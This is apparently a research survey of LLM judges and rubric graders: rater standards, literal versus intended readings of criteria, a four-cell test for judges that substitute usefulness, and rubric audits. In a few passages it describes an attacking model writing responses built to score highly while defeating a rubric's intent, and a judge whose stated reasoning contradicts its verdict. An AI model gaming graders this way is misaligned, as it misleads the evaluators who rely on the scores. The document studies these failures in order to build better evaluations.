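The clearest sign of an unstated standard comes from ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 that trained raters scored for grammar, vocabulary and other traits. Jev matched only 13.4% of the labels, and 99.5% of its wrong scores were too low. Yet its ranking of the essays correlated with the average human rating at 0.481, about as well as the two raters' rankings correlated with each other (0.483). Raising all of Jev's scores by one level would have increased its accuracy to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% rate at which the raters matched each other. Jev therefore put the essays in a reasonable order but scored them more strictly than the raters did.

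One possible reason is the wording of the grammar levels, which run from errors "throughout" to "many", "some", "minimal" and finally "few or no errors". Raters trained on learners' essays know how many errors are usual, but a judge has only these words. Jev and the three LLMs all did better on cohesion, whose levels describe features a reader can identify, such as transitional words.

The judges may also have had a stricter rubric than the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch added a note to each criterion saying that level 5 means "native-like facility", a phrase that the original rubric uses only for its top overall score. Every judge got the same criteria, but the wording sometimes differed from what the raters had seen.

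Both USR panels use the same wording to ask whether a reply is interesting. The judges' average scores were at most 0.31 levels below the labels on Topical-Chat but between 0.73 and 1.03 levels below on PersonaChat. Raters gave the top level in 34.7% of ratings on Topical-Chat and 59.4% on PersonaChat. They may have judged each reply against others in the same dataset, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, Topical-Chat replies draw on supplied facts, and the description of the top level mentions interesting facts.

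Judges are sometimes more lenient than people. One Topical-Chat criterion asks whether a reply is understandable, "independent of whether the response is on topic or otherwise well-formed". Human raters failed a reply about *Game of Thrones* that amounted to "I don't watch it but I don't really watch it". Every judge passed it, which fits the criterion better, because the speaker's meaning is clear even though the sentence is clumsy.

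Rao and Callison-Burch proposed these conventions as explanations after looking through the judges' errors. Nobody has yet added the missing standards to the criteria to see whether the disagreements disappear.

### The same confident errors

Rao and Callison-Burch also examined the 84 verdicts, 12 from each of the seven panels, in which Jev was most confident but disagreed with the label. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on the same items, and 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's answer.

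Judges that all tend to give low scores can be expected to repeat some of each other's answers. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each LLM gave the same wrong answer to other responses with the same criterion and label. At those rates, only 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated Jev's answer. Something about these particular responses must have led the judges to the same verdict.

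If a judge reads the criterion literally, it will be confident where the wording points clearly to one answer, and other literal judges will agree with it. Most of its confident "errors" will then be cases where the human label departs from the wording.

A shared proxy question would produce the same result. In eight of the 84 cases, every judge denied that a chatbot conversation, from a dataset published in 2020, discussed its topics "in depth". The judges may have applied the phrase literally, or compared the conversations with what a modern assistant would write. The raters may have substituted their own question, such as whether the conversation was deep for a chatbot.

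Many of the labels were also close calls. Of the 84 cases, 72 have individual ratings, and the raters were unanimous in only 10 of those. Rao and Callison-Burch list five possible causes: literal reading, missing conventions, shared training, a reluctance to give top marks, and disagreement among raters. They write that "our data cannot tell them apart" and suggest giving the same criteria to untrained readers. If those readers agreed with the judges, missing conventions would be the more likely cause, whereas agreement with the raters would point towards something the judges share.

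### The Decider exception

Results with a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, support part of this account. When Decider replaced Jev, the judges on all seven panels still agreed with one another more than with the labels. The LLMs repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

ELLIPSE was the exception. The Decider matched 47.1% of the labels when it chose among the levels and 51.0% when it rated the essays on a scale, almost as often as the raters matched each other. It was given the same criteria as the other judges and no sample essays. A judge can therefore apply the same text less strictly than Jev did, and can come close to the raters' standard without having it explained. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't explain this result, because none of the Decider's disclosed training sources mentions ELLIPSE.

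The Decider's agreement with the correctness labels in HelpSteer2 was 0.49, compared with at most 0.30 for the LLMs, but this may be because its training data included labels from that dataset. The correctness labels follow helpfulness so closely that the Decider may have learned the raters' habits, including any tendency to substitute helpfulness for correctness. Its higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that it applied the written criterion more faithfully. On LFQA, it was even more generous than the raters, giving the top factuality level to 70 of the 117 answers it scored.

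### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a judge and a person agree, they may have applied different standards. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out important information. It compares the verdicts and explanations of three LLM judges, under several rubrics, with those of clinicians.

In 8,725 comparisons, the judge and the clinician both found the answer incomplete. These would count as successes for the judge in an agreement rate, but the two gave the same main reason in only 24.6% of them. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about when to stop exercising and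 about conditions such as preeclampsia.

The judge and the clinician may both have applied the criterion. An answer can lack several important things, and readers have to decide for themselves which things are important. But someone who revised the answer based on the judge's explanation would leave out the warning that the clinician wanted.

When only the judge called an answer incomplete, it required information the clinician considered unnecessary in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric, which suggests a different standard. When only the clinician called an answer incomplete, the judge gave no sign of having detected the omission in 49% to 77% of cases. That looks more like a failure to detect it than a stricter or more literal reading.

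These percentages are approximate. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, classified the reasons using examples that the researchers had labelled. For the HealthBench answers, the verdicts attributed to clinicians came from GPT-4.1, which applied criteria that clinicians had written.

### The letter and the spirit of a criterion

The letter of a rubric criterion, meaning its exact words, can conflict with its spirit, meaning its purpose. Suppose a criterion requires that a response make no false claims about ibuprofen, and the response discusses only paracetamol. The response meets the letter of the criterion because it makes no claims about ibuprofen, but it fails its spirit because the rubric's author surely wanted a correct answer to a question about ibuprofen. A judge may notice that the response is off topic and still mark the criterion as met.

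That verdict correctly answers the criterion. The fault is in the rubric, which needs another criterion requiring the response to address ibuprofen. Until someone adds it, a literal judge will miss some failures the author cares about. A literal judge can also fail responses the author would probably accept, such as one that uses only a brand name when the criterion requires the word "ibuprofen".

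The literal reading is the right standard when the criterion's wording clearly covers the case and several people rely on the scores. They can then know what a score means, and anyone who dislikes a result can change the criterion and grade every response again. A judge that follows the spirit of the criterion has to guess what its author wanted. The easiest guess is a good response, so the judge may end up answering the proxy question "is this response useful?".

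A clumsily worded criterion can still have a definite literal answer. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user for more information, and the judge should return "true" only if the response passes. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reply that consisted only of such questions. The judge correctly explained that the reply should fail, then returned "true". The wording made this mistake more likely, but the judge still failed to follow the criterion.

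Some criteria have no literal answer for a particular response. One criterion in the Topical-Chat panel asks whether a reply makes good use of a supplied fact, but three of the 12 sampled conversations contain no fact. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the human labels were "met" for all 18 replies in those conversations, while each LLM marked 12 or 13 of them "not met". Neither verdict follows from the criterion, which assumes that there is a fact, so the replies should have been exempt from it.

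A criterion can also fail to cover the point that decides the verdict. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 exam answers. They all gave similar scores to the ten answers for which the official rules were clear. The other five answered a question for which the rules don't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

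On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 LLMs scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter examiner's reading. That examiner didn't depart from the rules, because the rules don't cover the case. This comes from a single question, but it shows why a consensus among judges can't settle what a criterion means.

How to fix an unclear criterion depends on whether it is ambiguous or vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because no exact height makes someone tall. The criterion's author can fix an ambiguous term by choosing a meaning. A vague criterion, such as "some errors in grammar", needs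 a cut-off or examples of essays at each level.

Disagreement among LLM judges can help identify criteria that allow several readings, but it can't establish which reading human raters used. Han and Kim had an LLM rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On the SummEval summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha), but their agreement with the expert ratings didn't detectably change. The rewritten rubric may have led the judges to agree on a different reading from the one the experts used.

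## How can a working grader be checked against its literal criteria?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example condensed from a real case. A user asks a coding assistant to print a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions tell it never to reveal secrets and never to mention that rule. It refuses, but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The LLM judge answers yes because the assistant refused to reveal the secret, but the right answer is no because the assistant's explanation paraphrased the hidden rule.

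The judge seems to have decided whether the assistant behaved safely, but a single verdict could be a one-off mistake. Anyone who runs a grader can check whether it is a pattern by collecting many responses for which the literal criteria and the safety question call for different verdicts.

### The procedure

1. Choose several criteria that code or a careful reader can decide, such as a word limit, a named fact or a required section.
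2. Write down the proxy question before looking at any verdicts, for example "is this response useful?".
3. Label every response twice. Code or a reader makes the literal check, and other people answer the proxy question without seeing the criterion.
4. Sort the responses into four cells (meets the criterion and useful, meets it but not useful, useful but fails it, neither) and collect the same number for each.
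5. Have the grader grade them in random order, without telling it the labels. The people who label the responses should not see its verdicts.
6. Compare the share of "met" verdicts in the four cells.

The first step is to remove criteria that are ambiguous or impossible to verify. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they checked from existing benchmarks for these reasons. One example is a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information when nothing specifies the date.

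In the third step, the people who judge usefulness should not know the criterion. If they did, they might count a missed word limit against the response, and the two labels would no longer be independent.

The hardest cells to fill are those for useful responses that fail the literal criterion and useless responses that meet it. A researcher can create such cases by deleting a required section from a useful response or adding it to a useless one. Real cases are better where they exist. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used models' original responses in *RubricEval* because artificial failures may not resemble real ones. The literal check should also be equally difficult in every cell. If the limit is 150 words, for example, useful responses that break it should exceed it by about as much as useless ones do.

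The grader should use its normal prompt and settings during the check. Peng and colleagues found that judges of coding work lost accuracy, often by ten points or more, when one prompt contained four or five criteria. A test with one criterion per prompt would therefore overstate the accuracy of a grader that normally receives five.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each row gives the percentage of "met" verdicts in the four cells.

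| Grader | Meets it, useful | Meets it, not useful | Fails it, useful | Fails it, not useful | Criterion effect | Usefulness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader being tested | 95 | 70 | 45 | 5 | 57.5 | 32.5 |
| Follows only the criterion | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Follows only usefulness | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows the criterion, with 10% random errors | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
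| Passes half of the failures, useful or not | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The criterion effect is how far the share of "met" verdicts rises when a response meets the criterion and its usefulness stays the same. The usefulness effect is the reverse:

- criterion effect = ½ × [(95 − 45) + (70 − 5)] = 57.5 points
- usefulness effect = ½ × [(95 − 70) + (45 − 5)] = 32.5 points

The tested grader responds more to the criterion than to usefulness, but a literal grader would not respond to usefulness at all. The tested grader's errors also fit the definition of substitution, because it is wrong on 5% of responses where the criterion and usefulness lead to the same answer and on 37.5% where they conflict.

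The last two rows show why a low criterion effect alone doesn't demonstrate substitution. Random errors and general leniency both reduce the criterion effect without producing a usefulness effect. The four percentages are worth reporting along with the averages because they show where the errors are. This grader's main fault is passing useful responses that fail the criterion.

### What an ordinary sample hides

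Suppose the same grader marks 1,000 ordinary responses. Of these, 550 meet the criterion and are useful, 350 are neither useful nor meet the criterion, 50 meet the criterion but aren't useful, and 50 are useful but don't meet it. The grader makes about 83 errors, so it agrees with the correct labels about 92% of the time. If the four groups were the same size, it would agree 79% of the time.

The ordinary sample also exaggerates the effect of the criterion. The grader marks "met" for 93% of the responses that meet the criterion and 10% of those that don't. This 83-point gap is much larger than 57.5 points because most of the responses that meet the criterion are also useful.

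Easy test cases can also hide errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether responses contained certain elements. On an early set of cases, total scores from judges in the same model family correlated with the correct totals at 0.99 or higher, which left no errors to study. On a harder set, the correlation was still 0.921, although 4.72% of the individual verdicts were wrong, most of them too lenient.

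The number of cases in each cell determines how precise the results are. The margin for either effect in the worked example is:

margin = 1.96 × ½ × √(sum over the four cells of p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of "met" verdicts in a cell and n is the number of responses in that cell. The table gives approximate 95% margins.

| Responses per cell | Margin for the 45% cell | Margin for the usefulness effect |
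|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±23 points |
| 25 | ±20 | ±15 |
| 50 | ±14 | ±10 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±7 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±4 |

Fifty responses per cell are plenty to detect a 32.5-point effect, but a 10-point effect needs at least 100. A random sample of 100 ordinary responses would have only about five in each conflicting cell, and the margin of error for the usefulness effect would be roughly ±30 points. Getting 100 responses in each conflicting cell would take about 2,000 ordinary responses, so searching for conflicts or creating them is usually less work.

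These margins assume that the cases are independent, but fifty responses graded on one criterion all depend on its wording. It is better to use many criteria with a few responses each. Claude Haiku 4.5's errors, for example, were concentrated in certain questions. The 95% interval that accounts for this runs from 2.6% to 6.9%, around an error rate of 4.72%.

### Controls for other explanations

A usefulness effect can have causes other than substitution, and several cheap controls help to rule them out.

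**Order and wording.** A grader that compares two responses should be given each pair in both orders. For a grader that judges one response, the prompt can list "not met" before "met" in half of the runs. Testing two or three paraphrases of the criterion that a person has confirmed are equivalent shows whether the result depends on one phrasing.

Grading each response several times separates unstable verdicts from consistent ones, because a majority vote can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a majority vote came from the first three to five votes, so a usefulness effect that remains after five votes is unlikely to be due to unstable verdicts.

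In a new conversation, the grader should answer only the proxy question, which is whether each response is useful. If its answers differ from people's, the human labels put some responses in the wrong cells for this grader. If its verdicts on the criterion for those responses follow its own view of usefulness, it is more likely to be substituting the proxy question for the criterion.

**The literal question on its own.** The grader should also state the fact that decides the verdict, such as the number of words. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), five judges reported between 79 and 120 words for the same text, and two of them reached opposite conclusions about its length. Counting errors alone should be equally common on useful and useless responses of the same length. But a grader that can't count may judge by its general impression instead. Usefulness would then affect verdicts on word limits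 much more than verdicts on required sections, which any grader can find.

A grader can't check a fact against a document it hasn't seen. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on claims that a source should support. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the source, they could judge little more than whether a claim was plausible.

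Code can also depart from what a criterion means. The program in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) counts anything between spaces as a word, including the symbols that mark a heading. It would fail a response that goes over the limit only because of one such symbol, although most readers would pass it. More than one person should therefore check the labels, particularly for responses near the limit, because readers can disagree. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of trained annotators agreed on 90.4% of the labels before they resolved their differences.

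In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program that read the judge's verdicts recorded 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect. It searched each reply for "correct" first, which also matches "incorrect", so it recorded those verdicts as correct. The researchers noticed because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves. An impossible total like this can come from the program rather than the grader, so it makes sense to check the program first.

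### Judges compared with code

Published comparisons of LLM judges with code checks cover only parts of the four-cell design, but they show how often judges miss literal requirements. *VerIF* (2025) found that code was more accurate than an LLM judge on length, format and keywords, but the judge did better on style and content.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), Su, Xu and colleagues built a set of 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 followed all their instructions and 429 broke at least one. Each set of instructions mixed requirements that code can check, such as a word count, with requirements about topic or tone. The researchers compared several ways of grading the writing with GPT-4.1.

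| Method | Violations passed | Compliant texts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Judge with an automatically optimised prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Debate between several roles | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
| Each requirement judged by the LLM, then combined by a logic solver | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| The same, with code for requirements that code can check | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

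The standard judge passed four-fifths of the texts that broke an instruction. Some had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words, an error that a judge of general quality would miss. But the judge passed 736 of the 820 texts overall, so it may have tended to pass most texts regardless of quality. GPT-4.1 also estimated word counts instead of counting. The set has no separate label for quality, so we can't tell which explanation is right. A measure in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* at least gives no credit for always giving the same answer. It subtracts a judge's rate of false alarms on matched correct answers from the share of faults the judge catches for the right reason.

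Code written by a language model also needs checking. The last method missed 23 violations, and in every case GPT-4.1 had altered the text when sending it to the checking program, and the altered version followed the instructions.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a hand-built program and an LLM judge with human graders on 120 computer tasks. The program agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items (97.3% and 92.2%), because one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The program could inspect the software's final state. The judge used the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to pick out the relevant steps, then scored each item from screenshots of those steps, in which a failed attempt can look almost right. The judge's errors may therefore come more from missing information than from answering a different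 question.

For reward models, the closest test is the "Precise Instruction Following" part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added a requirement, such as avoiding the letter "u", to each of 160 prompts. For each prompt, they used code to identify one response that met the requirement and three that didn't. They checked by hand that meeting the requirement had not made the response worse in other ways. The next table compares the results with those on "Focus", where the three wrong responses are off topic or otherwise fail to answer the prompt.

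| Grader | Precise Instruction Following | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 95.4% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

If quality and compliance were unrelated, a reward model that scored general quality and ignored the requirement would pick the right response about a quarter of the time. All these graders did better, so the requirement had some influence. But in many cases they either failed to detect the violation or gave more weight to something else. Adding poor responses that meet the requirement would help separate these two causes.

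Newer judges do much better on human-labelled criteria. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on coding work. The annotators' first labels scored 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding work against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as trained annotators.

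In most of their remaining errors, the judges either accepted partial evidence as enough or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. If all three had been answering the same proxy question, they should have shared more errors. But Peng and colleagues didn't group the outputs by their answers to any proxy question, so each model could still make most of its errors on good outputs that fail a particular criterion.

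### PReMISE, an audit of rubrics

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits the rubric instead of the judge, focusing on rubrics that apply to many prompts, such as a company's general guidelines for good answers. A vague rubric can fail even with a competent judge. For example, a judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the return policy allows 30 days.

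The audit covers four properties:

- **Structure:** three LLMs decide whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is consistent, can be assessed from the response, is concrete, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability:** the researchers measure agreement between three judges, stability over five runs of one judge, and stability over five paraphrases of each criterion.
- **Preference fit:** they measure whether the rubric helps a judge predict which response people preferred.
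- **Robustness:** an attacking model writes 500 responses per criterion that are meant to score highly while violating its intention.

The verified fool rate is the share of these attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that another model, the verifier, labels as exploits. The table gives results for four of the rubric sources. For PReMISE's own rubrics, it gives results before and after a repair that rewrites criteria to block exploits.

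| Source of the rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Comparisons that changed in at least one of five runs | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 4.39 | 0.519 | 27.4% | 36.0% |

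No rubric was best on every measure. Judges agreed well under Inverse CAI's rubric, which was also the easiest to exploit. They agreed least under Auto-Rubric's, which was the hardest to exploit, partly because its criteria applied to only about 3% of prompts in one dataset.

A rubric can make little difference to how well a judge predicts people's preferences. Keeping only the PReMISE criteria that pointed towards the responses people preferred raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the judges did about as well with no rubric. Across five combinations of judge and prompt, accuracy with the filtered rubric ranged from 1.7 points lower to 0.8 points higher than with no rubric. (In a sixth, DeepSeek-V3 often refused to answer without a rubric.) Predicting preferences is therefore a poor test of whether a judge applies its criteria.

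The fool rate comes closer to a literal check because it concerns responses that look good but fall short. However, it counts violations of a criterion's intention, so a response that meets the wording but defeats the purpose counts as an exploit, even though a literal grader should pass it. The rate also covers only one side of the four-cell design. A repair that made the judge stricter about everything would lower it too, so a complete check would include how many honest responses still score at least 7.

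The verifier is another weak point. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses, and a majority of them considered 19 to be exploits. The verifier flagged 22, including 16 of those 19. Most of its false alarms were technically correct responses in a suspicious style, so the verifier may itself have partly judged whether a response looked manipulative instead of whether it was an exploit.

### Criteria beyond the reach of code

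A grader that passes the four-cell test on word limits and required sections may still judge usefulness when asked whether a response "explains the risks clearly". Pan and colleagues' results show that accuracy on one type of criterion is a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Form, such as length, format and order | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Quality, such as whether the task is complete | 70.8% | 76.6% |
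| Style, such as tone | 74.7% | 78.5% |

GPT-4o did worst on form and o3-mini did best on it. A check limited to form would make o3-mini look 20 points better than GPT-4o, but the gap was only about 6 points on quality and 4 on style. These figures are approximate because LLMs produced most of the labels treated as correct, and these labels matched human decisions on 85% of a sample of 160.

Graders may substitute their general impression for the criterion more often when code can't decide the criterion. Whether a response explains something clearly, for example, is harder to check than whether it has a heading, and closer in meaning to whether it is useful. Several careful readers can extend the test to such criteria by judging the responses independently and keeping only those they agree on. This leaves out the borderline cases, where the grader's general impression may matter most.

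Many graders explain their verdicts, but an explanation need not show what caused the verdict. The judge in the secret-key example gave the proxy answer as its reason. Other explanations appear to apply the literal criterion but are wrong, as when a judge in *The Metanym Game* said a text had about 120 words and another judge counted 79. Han and Kim's judge explained correctly why a reply should fail and then passed it. A grader could also decide that a response is useful and then look for a passage that seems to meet the criterion. Explanations can suggest a proxy question to test, but only verdicts on cases where the proxy and the literal criterion give different answers can show whether the grader follows the proxy.

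## What keeps a grader to the criterion?

Developers try to keep graders to their criteria by splitting up the rubric, rewriting it or training the grader differently. They usually judge these remedies by agreement with human labels, but agreement can rise while substitution stays the same. The invented grader in the worked example agreed with 92% of the labels on 1,000 ordinary responses. It made about 45 errors on the 900 responses where the criterion and usefulness led to the same answer, and about 38 on the 100 where they conflicted. Removing all 45 errors would raise agreement to 96% without reducing substitution. Halving the 38 would reduce substitution but raise agreement only to 94%. Developers therefore need separate results for the conflicting responses to see which remedy reduces substitution.

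### One criterion at a time

Decomposition means giving the judge each criterion in a separate prompt, asking for "met" or "not met", and letting code add up the points. One verdict then can't influence the next, and the judge doesn't decide how much each criterion counts.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that works this way. It calculates scores as HealthBench does, but keeps them between 0 and 1. These limits can hide the judge's errors, since in the smoking example a reply that recommends smoking scores 0 whether or not the judge detects the fault. The judge can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and by default the software then leaves that criterion out. This option would suit the Topical-Chat conversations that contain no supplied fact.

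Rao and Callison-Burch tested the software on chemistry students' exam answers, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. It got 78.0% of 819 verdicts right, and 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. GPT-4 had scored 70.9% in an earlier study, but it is an older model, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of splitting the rubric into separate prompts. Measuring that effect would require testing Gemini 3 Flash with the whole rubric in one prompt.

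Another of their test sets, CHARM-100, comes closer to testing for substitution. Some of its 100 artificial chatbot conversations deliberately set one criterion against another, for example by including a natural-sounding reply that is factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label for factual accuracy in 87% of conversations, but that figure combines conflicting and ordinary cases, so it doesn't show how often the judge missed an error because the reply sounded natural. The judge also recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long, perhaps because it treated extra detail as a virtue.

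Putting each criterion in a separate prompt stops the criteria from affecting each other, but it doesn't make a judge apply any one of them. Stronger evidence for this comes from the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, in which UnifiedReward-7B read only one criterion at a time and still usually made the same choice under conflicting criteria. Each prompt still contains the whole response, so a judge can still grade its general quality.

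*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that judges gave different scores when they graded several criteria together rather than separately, and that the gap grew with the number of criteria. On research questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by 0.20 on average with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. The researchers trained judges to close this gap, using a slowly updated copy of each judge as a teacher that saw one criterion at a time. For Qwen3-8B, the share of research answers on which every joint verdict matched the separate one rose from 22% to 59%.

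More consistent verdicts were not always more accurate. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when grading the criteria together and 72.9% when grading them separately. Training lowered these figures to 73.1% and 70.6%. The study did not test cases where the criterion and general quality conflicted.

Other studies favour grading in smaller parts. Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they graded one requirement at a time than when they graded a whole checklist. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. The method raised judges' accuracy by up to 17.7 points on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs that mostly tests correctness. But it also extends what the rubric covers, so splitting may not explain the whole gain.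 Rao and Callison-Burch also had judges grade one criterion at a time by default in their comparison of nine panels, to avoid halo effects. Their main finding did not change when judges graded the whole rubric at once.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a less favourable conclusion. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

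- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and code adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into narrower criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt with the lowest error on artificial examples.

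They used four benchmarks with expert grades: school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents ordering DNA (TwistDNA). Each cell below shows the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. The figure for the single rubric comes first, then the figure for the split version, which was criteria decomposition for the first two benchmarks and the list of items for the other two.

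| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

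Splitting the criteria across separate prompts increased every judge's error on three of the four benchmarks. On BioTAQ, which had only 48 answers, it helped the three smaller judges, though only Claude 3.5 Haiku improved by much. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, and BioTAQ's biology questions had up to 22 items each.

These results don't show that separate prompts are harmful in themselves. Criteria decomposition also replaced the original rubric with criteria written by a model, and used artificial answers to set their weights. Either change could have increased the error. On HarmBench, the human graders essentially decided whether a response carried out a harmful request, so there was little to split into separate criteria.

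The comparison also provides little evidence on whether judges substitute a general impression for the criterion. The essay experts gave each essay one overall score, so a judge that relied on its general impression would have been answering the right question. None of the four benchmarks separates out the cases where a criterion conflicts with general quality.

Having a model rewrite the instructions was riskier than splitting them. On HarmBench, metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436, and prompt optimisation raised it to 0.469. With the optimised prompt, four of the five judges had the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188. They may have given nearly every record the same score.

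### What the rubric asks for

The rubric may be the reason a judge seems too strict or too lenient. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 artificial cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses. Judges graded 24 correct reports on these systems and 48 with a planted flaw, such as a missed or invented weakness. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check in the rubric. The researchers varied the checks, their format, the judge and the rule for combining the answers.

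| What changed | Versions compared | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Six checks written by hand; twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8%; 4.2% |
| Format of the hand-written checks | Checklist; paragraph; a score for each check | 95.8%; 97.9%; 95.8% |
| Judge, with the hand-written checklist | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 | 95.8% to 100% |
| Rule for combining answers | Every check must pass; one may fail | 5.6%; 69.4% |

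The last row uses a larger set of reports and a shorter rubric that Opus wrote. In the other rows, the rubrics caught every flawed report.

Opus's checks failed correct reports by requiring things the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A single unnecessary check is enough to fail a report. And if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten.

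These reports are a useful test of substitution, although Asgari and colleagues did not set out to study it. A correct report with no advice on repairs is good by the standard of the task, but it fails a check that requires such advice. A judge that graded only general quality would have passed it under both rubrics. The judges passed nearly all the correct reports under one rubric and failed nearly all of them under the other. This is good evidence that they responded to the checks, but it doesn't show that they answered every check correctly, because one "no" among twelve was enough to fail a report.

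A judge can also agree with people without following its written criteria. Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on RAGTruth, a set of responses that human annotators had checked for claims unsupported by a source. The judge passed 41.2% of the responses that the annotators considered faithful when its ten checks were in a checklist, and 75.0% when the same checks were in a paragraph. One check ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports, but the annotators had accepted light inferences. The paragraph version agreed better with the annotators, possibly because the judge let its overall view outweigh a failed check.

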